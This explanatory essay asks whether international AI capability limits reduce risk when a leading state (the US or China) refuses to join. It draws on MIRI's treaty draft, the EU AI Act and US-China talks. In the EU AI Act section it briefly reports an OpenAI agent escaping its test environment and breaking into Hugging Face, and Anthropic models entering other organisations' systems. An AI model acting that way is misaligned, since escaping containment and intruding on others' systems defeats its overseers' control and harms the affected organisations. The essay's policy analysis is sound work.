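# Do international AI limits reduce risk when a leading state refuses to join?

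## What a partial AI agreement is and which states have stayed out

Proposed international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) would restrict how capable AI systems may become or how fast developers may build them. Supporters fear that AI is developing faster than anyone can make it safe. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humanity staying in control of systems a thousand times more capable than people. Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A national ban would not stop developers in other countries, which is why there is interest in agreements between states.

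Only two leading states, the United States and China, have developers who build AI at or near the frontier, which is the capability of the most advanced system in existence. Either could refuse to sign an agreement on AI limits. An agreement that at least one of them has not joined is a partial agreement. The leading state outside it is the absent state, and the states inside make up the coalition. A coalition might include the other leading state, or it might consist entirely of middle powers such as Japan, the Netherlands or the United Kingdom, which have economic or technological weight but do not build frontier AI.

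People disagree about whether such an agreement would make anyone safer. Some think any slowdown by a major developer helps. Others expect the absent state to continue as before, leaving the danger about the same and the coalition weaker. Still others think the limits matter less than the pressure they put on the absent state to join.

### Kinds of capability limit

A capability limit is a rule that restricts how powerful an AI system may become or how developers may build it. The easiest limit to write down is a cap on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform to produce a model. More compute tends to yield a more capable model. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each sustains per second and by the number of seconds they run. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 100 days (8.64 million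 seconds) perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. An inspector who knows how many chips a data centre holds, how fast they are and how long they ran can therefore calculate, without seeing the model, the maximum compute that training there could have used.

A fixed cap on training compute weakens over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If better methods halved the requirement every year, then after three years the cap would allow a model with capabilities that would have required eight times the permitted compute at the start. The cap therefore has to fall over time to stay as strict.

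Research restrictions aim to address this gap. They would ban or require licenses for certain research, such as work on more efficient training methods or on AI systems that do AI research on their own. They are harder to enforce than caps because a promising idea can come from a few people and leaves nothing that customs officers or satellites could detect.

An agreement could control the supply of chips by obliging its members to register advanced chips, keep them in declared data centres, or refuse to sell them to outsiders. Governments already use chip controls, but against each other. The United States requires licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China, and on 16 November 2026 its Commerce Department tightened access further, including to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military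 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These export controls do not restrict American developers, whereas an agreed limit would bind the states that sign it.

Rules on military use are a borderline case under this definition. They govern what an army does with a system, such as whether software may order a strike without a person's approval, but don't limit how powerful the system becomes. They belong here mainly because states have come closest to written rules on military AI.

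### Refusing, leaving and cheating

A leading state can escape an agreement's restraint by never joining, by withdrawing, or by violating it in secret while remaining a member. Arguments about partial agreements often confuse these cases. All three have occurred under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most of its members from building nuclear weapons. India never joined, North Korea joined and then announced its withdrawal in 2003, and Iraq remained a member through the 1980s while running a secret weapons programme.

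These cases differ in how much the other members know and when they learn it. A state that refuses from the outset breaks no promise and deceives nobody. The coalition can take the outsider's freedom into account when it sets its own limits, for instance by agreeing that they lapse if the outsider pulls too far ahead. A state that withdraws has already benefited from the others' restraint, perhaps for years, and can choose to leave when leaving benefits it most. A notice period gives the remaining members some time to react.

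An agreement is partial from the start when a state openly refuses to join. Cheating is a different problem because it is secret, so the honest members keep slowing down in the belief that their rival is doing the same. The remedy for cheating is verification, meaning inspections and technical checks, which does little about a state that has openly declined to let inspectors in. The objection that a state would only cheat is therefore a serious one to a universal agreement, but it leaves open whether an agreement without that state would be worth having.

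### When a partial agreement counts as a success

A partial agreement reduces risk if catastrophe is less likely with it than with no agreement at all:

P(catastrophe | partial agreement) < P(catastrophe | no agreement)

A partial agreement reduces risk if it makes catastrophe less likely than it would be with no agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% with no agreement, 17% with a partial one and 8% with a universal one. The partial agreement passes this test, even though most of the danger remains. Its failure to reach 8% is no reason to reject it, because the absent state's refusal has already ruled out a universal agreement. But if the absent state responds by speeding up its AI development, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 22%, the partial agreement fails the test, whatever its members intended.

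Without an agreement, states would still pass their own laws, impose export controls and hold talks, so a partial agreement should be credited only with what it adds to these. Its effects include everything that follows from signing, such as work that moves abroad, ground that the coalition loses, and any change in the odds that the absent state joins later. The effect on those odds can be large, and it can reduce overall risk even if the agreement achieves nothing directly. Suppose the risk is 20% with or without a partial agreement and 8% under a universal one. If the partial agreement raises the chance of a universal agreement from 10% to 30%, overall risk falls from 18.8% (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 8) to 16.4% (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 8).

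"Catastrophe" covers several dangers, and the same agreement might lower one while raising another:

- Loss of control: AI systems pursue ends that people did not choose, and people can no longer stop them.
- Misuse: a government, group or individual uses a capable system to do harm on a vast scale, through a cyberattack or a biological weapon, for example.
- War: a machine's error, or one state's fear of a rival's progress, starts an armed conflict or makes one worse.
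- Domination by one state: a single government gets far enough ahead to impose its will on all the others.

### The Paris and A Coruña declarations

States have signed very little so far, and the leading states have declined to sign some of it. The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 ended with a declaration that favoured "inclusive and sustainable" AI but would not have required developers to slow down. About 60 states signed, including China, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security in enough depth.

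A year later, in February 2026, 85 states attended a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 endorsed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them, according to a Reuters report carried by Asia Financial. South Korea, Canada, Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands and Ukraine signed. The declaration contains 20 principles and is not legally binding. Its signatories affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encourage clear chains of command, and agree to share information on how they oversee such weapons at home, "where consistent with national security". The text also covers risk assessment, testing and the training of personnel.

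Around 60 states, including the United States but not China, had earlier endorsed a modest "blueprint for action" that came out of the summits in The Hague (2023) and Seoul (2024). Support may have shrunk because the wording grew firmer. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. But several delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments wary of joint statements in general. With both causes at work, the fall from about 60 to 35 is a poor measure of how much firmer wording reduces support.

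The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, whose country signed the agreement, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side would be better off if all held back, but each has reason to press on whatever the others do. He added that the speed of Russia and China made him want both faster development and more work on responsible use.

The absent state has changed from one text to the next. The United States endorsed the military blueprint without China, then refused to sign in Paris, where China did sign. Neither country endorsed the A Coruña text. The US shift between the blueprint and A Coruña looks a little like a withdrawal, but the United States broke no commitment, because each summit produced a separate text. A coalition would be taking a risk if it designed its rules around one permanent outsider.

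It is hard to tell from these refusals how a state would respond to a binding limit. A state that turns down a declaration with no legal force seems unlikely to accept a cap on its own developers. But such a declaration offers a leading state almost nothing in return, whereas a serious agreement would offer restraint by its main rival, so a state that refused the declaration might still accept the agreement.

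### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Both leading states stayed out of the A Coruña text, but they were also opening talks with each other. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, he and Donald Trump agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the talks may not be about superintelligence in the stricter sense.

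On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges could make development safer on both sides, but they would not cap it. In mid-November VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the emergency channel for incidents was not yet operational and that the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The same report covered the San Francisco Declaration, in which the United States and nine partners, but not China, pledged to protect AI supply chains.

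Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Chinese readout included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The two presidents also issued a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin that day. Its four points concern United Nations reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear risk. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State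 Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI.

Stronger claims followed a day later, but only in spoken remarks. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

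There are good reasons not to rely on either statement. VOA found no mention of the military understanding in any written document from the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account refers to human control over AI in general and names no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Bessent also did not define the central term. A commander might satisfy the rule by approving a whole operation once, or might have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

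Joe Biden and Xi set a precedent in November 2024 when they agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover far more military activity, but it would not limit competition over AI capability. He said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead.

It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November. At the start of December, a fourth Trump-Xi meeting of the year was days away, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), and it could change the situation. The US and Chinese militaries were also trying to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents between them. Accident prevention is an older and simpler subject than AI, but progress had been slow amid differing views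 within the US administration.

### No binding limit so far

All of these texts and announcements are declarations or preliminary talks. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no binding international limit on how capable an AI system may become. The closest binding instruments are the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI and the European Union's AI Act. The convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The AI Act sets a training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations, but a developer that crosses it takes on extra duties and may continue building.

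No state has yet been subject to a partial capability limit on AI, so the question of what happens when a leading state refuses to join is mostly about proposals. Nobody can compare the world before and after such a limit. The evidence has to come from reasoning about incentives, how states and companies already respond to one another, and older limits on other weapons.

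## The case that partial limits lower risk

AI developers need chips, skilled staff, money and customers, and many of these come from abroad. If the states that sign an agreement withhold them, developers in a state that refuses to join may make slower progress. Defenders of partial limits rely heavily on this argument.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, has developed the argument in detail. MIRI believes that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone, and it wants governments to halt development until someone knows how to do it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, though they accept that governments currently lack the will to sign it. In a companion essay, *Would ASI development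 in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (2025), the MIRI Technical Governance Team addresses the objection that some countries would stay out.

The team acknowledges that one reckless project outside the agreement could make every member's sacrifice worthless, and that a halt binding only the careful countries lets the careless ones move ahead. It still concludes that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker", because the members could make dangerous work elsewhere slow, expensive and easy to spot.

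### How MIRI's agreement would work on outsiders

The members would first ban domestic training runs above 10^24 operations. Some existing models exceeded that limit, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval from inspectors, and smaller ones would not. The members would also ban research into more efficient training, which would allow more capable models to be built under the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year.

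A ban on assistance would extend the halt beyond the members' territory. Members and their citizens could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research, or supply chips and tools for it, wherever the research took place. If a company in one country hired an engineer in a second to remotely operate chips in a third, each member would have to stop the part that falls under its own laws, so the company could not escape the ban by splitting up the work. Researchers who moved to a non-member state to continue banned work would risk arrest.

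Members would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for an outsider to recruit. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work, is a precedent. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Such a small group is easier to track, but an outsider could gain a lot by recruiting only a few of them.

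Members would also move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, into declared sites under inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a cluster small enough to avoid inspection would be too slow for a banned training run. By default, members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders.

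An outsider might try to rent computing power over the internet instead. The draft would allow this, but inspectors would check what the chips were doing, whoever the customer was. They could measure power use and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work to check the declaration. If these checks proved too weak, members could stop renting to outsiders altogether. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects the chips that outsiders already own to matter less over time, as they wear out and become obsolete.

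Members would also share satellite and spy intelligence about secret projects through a central office, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The draft encourages members to look for dangerous work in non-member states but doesn't require it. Its inspections at 24 hours' notice would bind only members, so the coalition would depend on surveillance and informants in non-member states.

States that join the agreement could keep using AI chips under supervision and would have access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes. Richer members would help poorer ones with costs and technical expertise. Outsiders would lose access to chips, and members could ban imports of their AI services. The ban would partly protect companies inside the coalition from foreign rivals that spend less on safety. The team fears that without this protection, companies would lobby their governments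 not to join.

If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, members would normally start with sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, they could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. A state that took such action would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that members need not take part in enforcement against non-members but must not obstruct reasonable measures.

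A member that withdrew would face the same treatment. It would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters before leaving. Scher and colleagues concede that such rules are hard to enforce. North Korea, for example, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

*The Coalition* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, includes force in its proposal because the team doubts that threats would deter everyone. The team thinks some governments and companies would find the promise of superintelligence so attractive that the coalition would have to make building it impossible. The paper compares the coalition to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. Those allies set out to defeat a threat they could no longer deter. The team acknowledges that the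 comparison is imperfect because superintelligence is a less clear and less external threat than an invading army.

### MIRI assumes that both leading states join

The design depends on the United States and China. They would be the only initial members of the council that runs the agreement, and inspectors from both would have to approve every monitored training run. Scher and colleagues write that no such agreement would be viable without both countries. Even in the scenario in *The Coalition*, one of them is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other is worried enough to hesitate. MIRI calls partial adoption "not a deal-breaker", but it is referring to outsiders that have few chips and depend on trade with Washington or Beijing.

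MIRI's case is fairly strong for outsiders of that kind. Its main weakness is that better training methods could make up for a shortage of chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts this but thinks it would take "many years". The wait depends heavily on how fast methods improve. By a rough calculation, an outsider with a thousandth of the computing power that a dangerous system would need today would have to wait a little over six years if that requirement fell threefold a year.

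A month after that essay, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), on how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. At sixtyfold a year, the wait would be under two years. An isolated outsider would probably improve more slowly than that, because it could no longer use new methods from researchers in the coalition. But it is uncertain how much time the agreement would gain, even against a weak outsider.

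Most of the mechanisms in MIRI's draft would be less effective if the outsider were the United States or China. Both countries already have large data centres and many skilled researchers, and the ban on assistance cannot stop their citizens from working in their own country. Access to the coalition's computers would do little to persuade a state that has plenty of its own. Attacking its data centres could start a war between nuclear powers. A coalition might still restrict the outsider's supply of new chips, but the draft's other means of control were designed for weaker states.

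The MIRI Technical Governance Team also calls a halt by the leading country alone "most likely insufficient", because the country in second place would catch up and carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. These are rough figures from late 2025, and the gap between the two countries can change with each new model.

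### What a coalition could still achieve

Limits could still reduce risk without one of the leading states, although the case is weaker. Fewer developers would be trying independently to build superintelligence, so there would be fewer chances for a fatal mistake. How much this helps depends on how dangerous each attempt is. MIRI thinks almost any attempt with present methods would end in disaster, so for MIRI the main benefit of removing some developers is delay. Someone who thinks each project has a modest chance of going wrong has more reason to value having fewer projects.

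The time gained depends on which state refuses to join. If the United States stopped and China did not, the frontier would not advance until Chinese developers reached it, which MIRI estimates would take about six months. Progress after that might be slower, because Chinese developers would no longer have American models to learn from. If China stopped and the United States did not, the frontier would keep moving at the American pace. China's restraint would then gain time only if American developers felt less pressure and chose to slow down. The same is true of a coalition of middle powers, since they don't build frontier systems.

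Six months is short compared with what MIRI thinks is necessary. Scher and colleagues say that a five-year pause, for example, might reduce risk substantially but still be too short to make superintelligence safe. But a few months could be enough for smaller jobs, such as testing existing models more thoroughly or repairing computer systems that AI could help criminals attack. That time could also allow diplomats to negotiate with the absent state.

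A coalition could also build a working verification system before the absent state was ready to join. This may be the most lasting benefit, because the technology takes time to develop. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for secure monitoring devices inside chips. If coalition members started now, a state that changed its mind in 2030 might be able to join a system that had already been tested. Otherwise it would have to join an agreement that nobody could yet check, or wait several more years.

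Some of this work needs no treaty. One project that the MIRI Technical Governance Team published in 2026 studies limits on the connections between chips. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one, so an inspector could fit connections fast enough for running a model but too slow for training one. A middle power could try this in its own data centres.

MIRI expects the United States and China to develop the checks together and other countries to adopt them later. A coalition could instead develop the checks first and have a leading state adopt them later, but that state might not trust equipment designed by others. The MIRI draft addresses this distrust by letting the United States and China each run its own verification programme. To attract either country, a coalition would need to let that country examine and perhaps change the system. The coalition would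 also have less practice checking the largest data centres, since many would be in the absent state.

### Market access and the EU AI Act

A coalition can also set conditions for companies that want to sell to its population, including companies from the state that refused to join. The European Union's AI Act already applies to developers based elsewhere that sell there, though it doesn't cap capability.

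The EU's AI Act applies to any company offering a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. Developers of models that could cause widespread harm must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect them from cyberattacks and report serious incidents, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. The same report notes that releasing a model under an open licence doesn't exempt its developer from the duties on large-scale risk.

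The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists powers to evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers. For failures such as inadequate safeguards, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could pay up to €1.5 billion. A very rich company might be willing to pay that, but it would find it harder to give up the European market.

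The Commission's AI Office first used its powers on 29 August, when it sent developers formal requests for information. One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests, so the Commission was questioning developers from both leading states without needing either government's permission.

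The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed a limit of the Act. In July, an OpenAI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered other organisations' systems in three cases. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office is investigating both companies, and notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies.

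They disagree because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, although the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubt the Act covers these incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. When Hardwareluxx reported on the requests, the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

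Even on the Commission's reading, the Act does little to restrict a system that a company uses only internally. A developer could build something far more capable than its public models, use it for AI research and never offer it to a European customer. MIRI worries about this stage because a dangerous system could escape human control before anyone tried to sell it. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous, cash.ch reports. A company could follow that advice and keep using the system internally. The Act also excludes systems built solely for military use, and a developer with few European customers could leave the EU market.

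The Commission also has few people to check compliance. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit has 36 staff. OpenAI's announcement of a single model, GPT-5, lists 470 contributors. The Commission therefore depends a good deal on what companies tell it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out ways to comply, which may make checking easier.

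A coalition that wanted stricter rules could make market access depend on everything a company does, including what it builds for its own use. A developer might then have to admit inspectors to its laboratories at home in order to sell anything in the coalition. Such a rule would come much closer to a capability limit, and it would give companies a better incentive than MIRI's proposed import ban, which could shut out a careful company only because its government had not signed. Whether a company accepted these terms would depend on how many customers it stood to lose and whether its own government allowed foreign inspectors in.

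## The case that limits missing a major developer achieve little

Even if a coalition set strict conditions for selling in its market, developers in the absent state could still build what they liked for their own government and customers. Some sceptics of partial limits argue that the chance of catastrophe stays the same, so the limits have no value. Others make the weaker claim that limits would reduce the risk slightly, but not enough to justify their drawbacks.

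To refute the strong claim, defenders of partial limits need to show only one way that such limits make catastrophe less likely on balance. The weak claim is harder to refute because the size of the reduction matters. If an agreement cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 19%, its defenders would have to show that this was worth the income and military strength its members gave up, or find an agreement that did as much while requiring them to give up less. Some of the downsides are themselves risks, such as a greater chance that a hostile state comes to dominate the others.

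Sceptics have different fears. Donald Trump and his vice president, JD Vance, worry more about losing to China than about AI itself. So do McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, an article for the legal website Lawfare. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, fear AI and would prefer slower progress, but doubt that one side can slow down alone.

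### One uncontrolled project is enough

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an essay for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) points out that neither a superintelligence that escaped human control nor a disease engineered with an AI system's help would stop at a coalition's borders. Either would endanger people everywhere, including those whose governments had signed an agreement. MIRI concedes that a single reckless project could be enough to cause such a disaster.

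This argument shows that partial limits have no value only if the projects that continue are almost certain to end in disaster. If n projects each have an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose an agreement stops three projects out of five. If each project has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk falls only from 99.999% to 99%. If each has a 5% chance, the risk falls by more than half, from about 23% to about 10%.

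Sceptics can reply that the projects' risks aren't independent, because developers use similar methods and a basic flaw in those methods might be fatal in every project. If there is a 20% chance of such a flaw, stopping three projects out of five leaves the risk at 20%. Partial limits would then help only by gaining time for someone to find the flaw, and only if the remaining developers were slower or were willing to act on the discovery.

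Criminals can choose which AI model to misuse, so the one with the weakest safeguards matters most, but only if they can get access to it. A state that refuses to join an international limit may still keep dangerous models away from criminals, since an attack could hit its own people. This argument therefore supports the strong claim, that limits missing a major developer achieve little, only if nearly every AI project is deadly, or if all of them share the same flaw and extra time wouldn't help.

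### The careful slow down and the reckless continue

Anthropic used this argument in February 2026 to explain why it was dropping a promise from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Since 2023 the company had said it would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic writes that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

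Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that commitments by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic's promise to pause had never been as firm as many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace an escape clause back to the first version of the policy, which let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been free to revise its commitments. Anthropic changed the promise before it had to keep it, so the episode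 is evidence of what a safety-minded company expects from pausing alone, but it doesn't show what such a pause would do.

Amodei and Hassabis had made a similar case a month earlier at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Hassabis said he would support a pause if every company and country joined, and Amodei said a slower pace would be better for the world, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. When the moderator suggested that Amodei could slow down, he replied that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace. Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop* reports that he preferred to gain time by refusing to sell them chips.

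The argument is weaker for states than for a single company. Most of Anthropic's closest rivals are also American, so an agreement that included the United States could bind them all at once. If China stayed out, American developers would still have to worry about Chinese ones, but no longer about each other. News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and that Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed support. American law could hold companies to such a slowdown, but an agreement without the United States could not, and Anthropic's worry would then apply in full.

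The argument also assumes that the states slowing down are at the frontier, so it doesn't apply to a coalition of middle powers.

The argument also assumes that the absent state is the less careful one. That would be far from obvious if the United States stayed out and China joined. Chinese authorities have published a third version of their AI safety governance framework, according to ifeng's *特朗普泼脏水* (2026), while Trump prefers to let American companies regulate themselves. Nobody can judge how a laboratory behaves from a government's documents, but those documents give no reason to assume that the state that refuses is always more reckless.

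The best reply is to make restraint conditional, as Anthropic does in its policy, which kept an appendix on competitors in the July 2026 version. If the company has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor at that level has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. A coalition could adopt a similar rule and slow down only while it was clearly ahead, but it would need to know how far behind the absent state was. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and a government that hides its projects would make this harder.

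Another reply, from Williams and Freund, is that a real pause would have hurt Anthropic so much that it would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act. They still think Anthropic's problem is real, and they had doubted the company would ever pause. They add that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

### Work, people and money move abroad

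A developer that faces a strict limit at home might train its next model in a country without one, and its researchers, investors and customers might follow. This is leakage, a term economists also use when factories move abroad to avoid a carbon tax. Leakage hurts a coalition both by taking work away from it and by giving that work to the absent state.

Suppose the coalition and the absent state each do 100 units of frontier AI work. The coalition's limits cut its own work by 60 units, 15 of which move to the absent state. The world total falls from 200 to 155, but the absent state now does 115 units and may reach dangerous capabilities sooner. The agreement has helped if risk depends on the total amount of frontier work, but made things worse if it depends on the fastest project.

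Trump described this kind of leakage on 29 September 2026, when he told reporters that Xi Jinping "will take every data center that we don't want" (Yadav, *'Xi will take every data centre we don't want'*). He was speaking after a meeting with technology executives, who had agreed to try to ease local opposition to data centres. He seems to have meant projects that American communities reject, but he gave no example of one that had moved. US export controls would also make it hard to equip a Chinese site with the best American chips.

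Money moves more easily. According to Transformer, Altman was reportedly meeting Middle Eastern investors in January 2026 about a funding round of more than $50 billion. If a limit made OpenAI less profitable, such investors could instead fund a company in the absent state.

Customers might also prefer more capable foreign models. McBride and Thierer write that many AI companies have refused to release models to European consumers because of European regulation. A European business that wants those models has a reason to move some of its work elsewhere. But customers can switch only if the state that refused to join lets them. By July 2026 the Trump administration was blocking even allies from the most powerful American models, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

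Leakage would probably be worst if the United States stayed out and European countries joined the coalition, because researchers and investors already move easily between the two. An American researcher who wanted to join a Chinese laboratory, by contrast, would face suspicion from both governments. Nobody has measured leakage from a binding capability limit, so the one-quarter figure in the example is only an illustration.

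A leading state that stays outside the agreement already has most of what would leak to it from member countries. Another hundred researchers would help a small country start an AI programme, but would add much less to the thousands already working in the United States or China. The exceptions are a few people with rare knowledge, and chips if the absent state is short of them. A coalition could therefore concentrate on keeping those, for instance by paying key researchers to do safety work, as MIRI proposes. The agreement could be useful without stopping all leakage, but it would have to stop enough to avoid speeding up the leading project.

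### Members lose power and gain false assurance

Trump's main objection is that a country that holds back will lose power to one that doesn't. On 29 September he said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that there would be one winner and one loser, according to ifeng, citing the South China Morning Post. Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’* reports that he had told the UN General Assembly much the same that month and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control AI".

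Trump gave other reasons on the same day. He said joint work with China would mean "giving away secrets", according to MyJoyOnline's *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI*. He also promised to "never stifle" the technology. Associated Press' *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that he and technology executives signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews.

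Vance took a similar position at the Paris summit in February 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Washington Times, 2025). He thought countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories. He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Associated Press, 2025). In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article on the website of the Office of Senator Jim Banks.

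All three argue that the United States should not restrain itself. Members of a coalition could use the same reasoning against limits that the United States refused to accept. The Dutch defence minister's "prisoner's dilemma" is a milder version of this reasoning.

The argument assumes that the winner can control what it builds. If a superintelligence escaped human control, the country that built it first would gain nothing from winning the race. Trump offered a partial answer on 13 September, when he said that winning would itself help to address AI's risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). A leading country might have more influence over safety standards and more resources for defence. But it could use those advantages only if it survived building the technology, and a race leaves less time for safety work.

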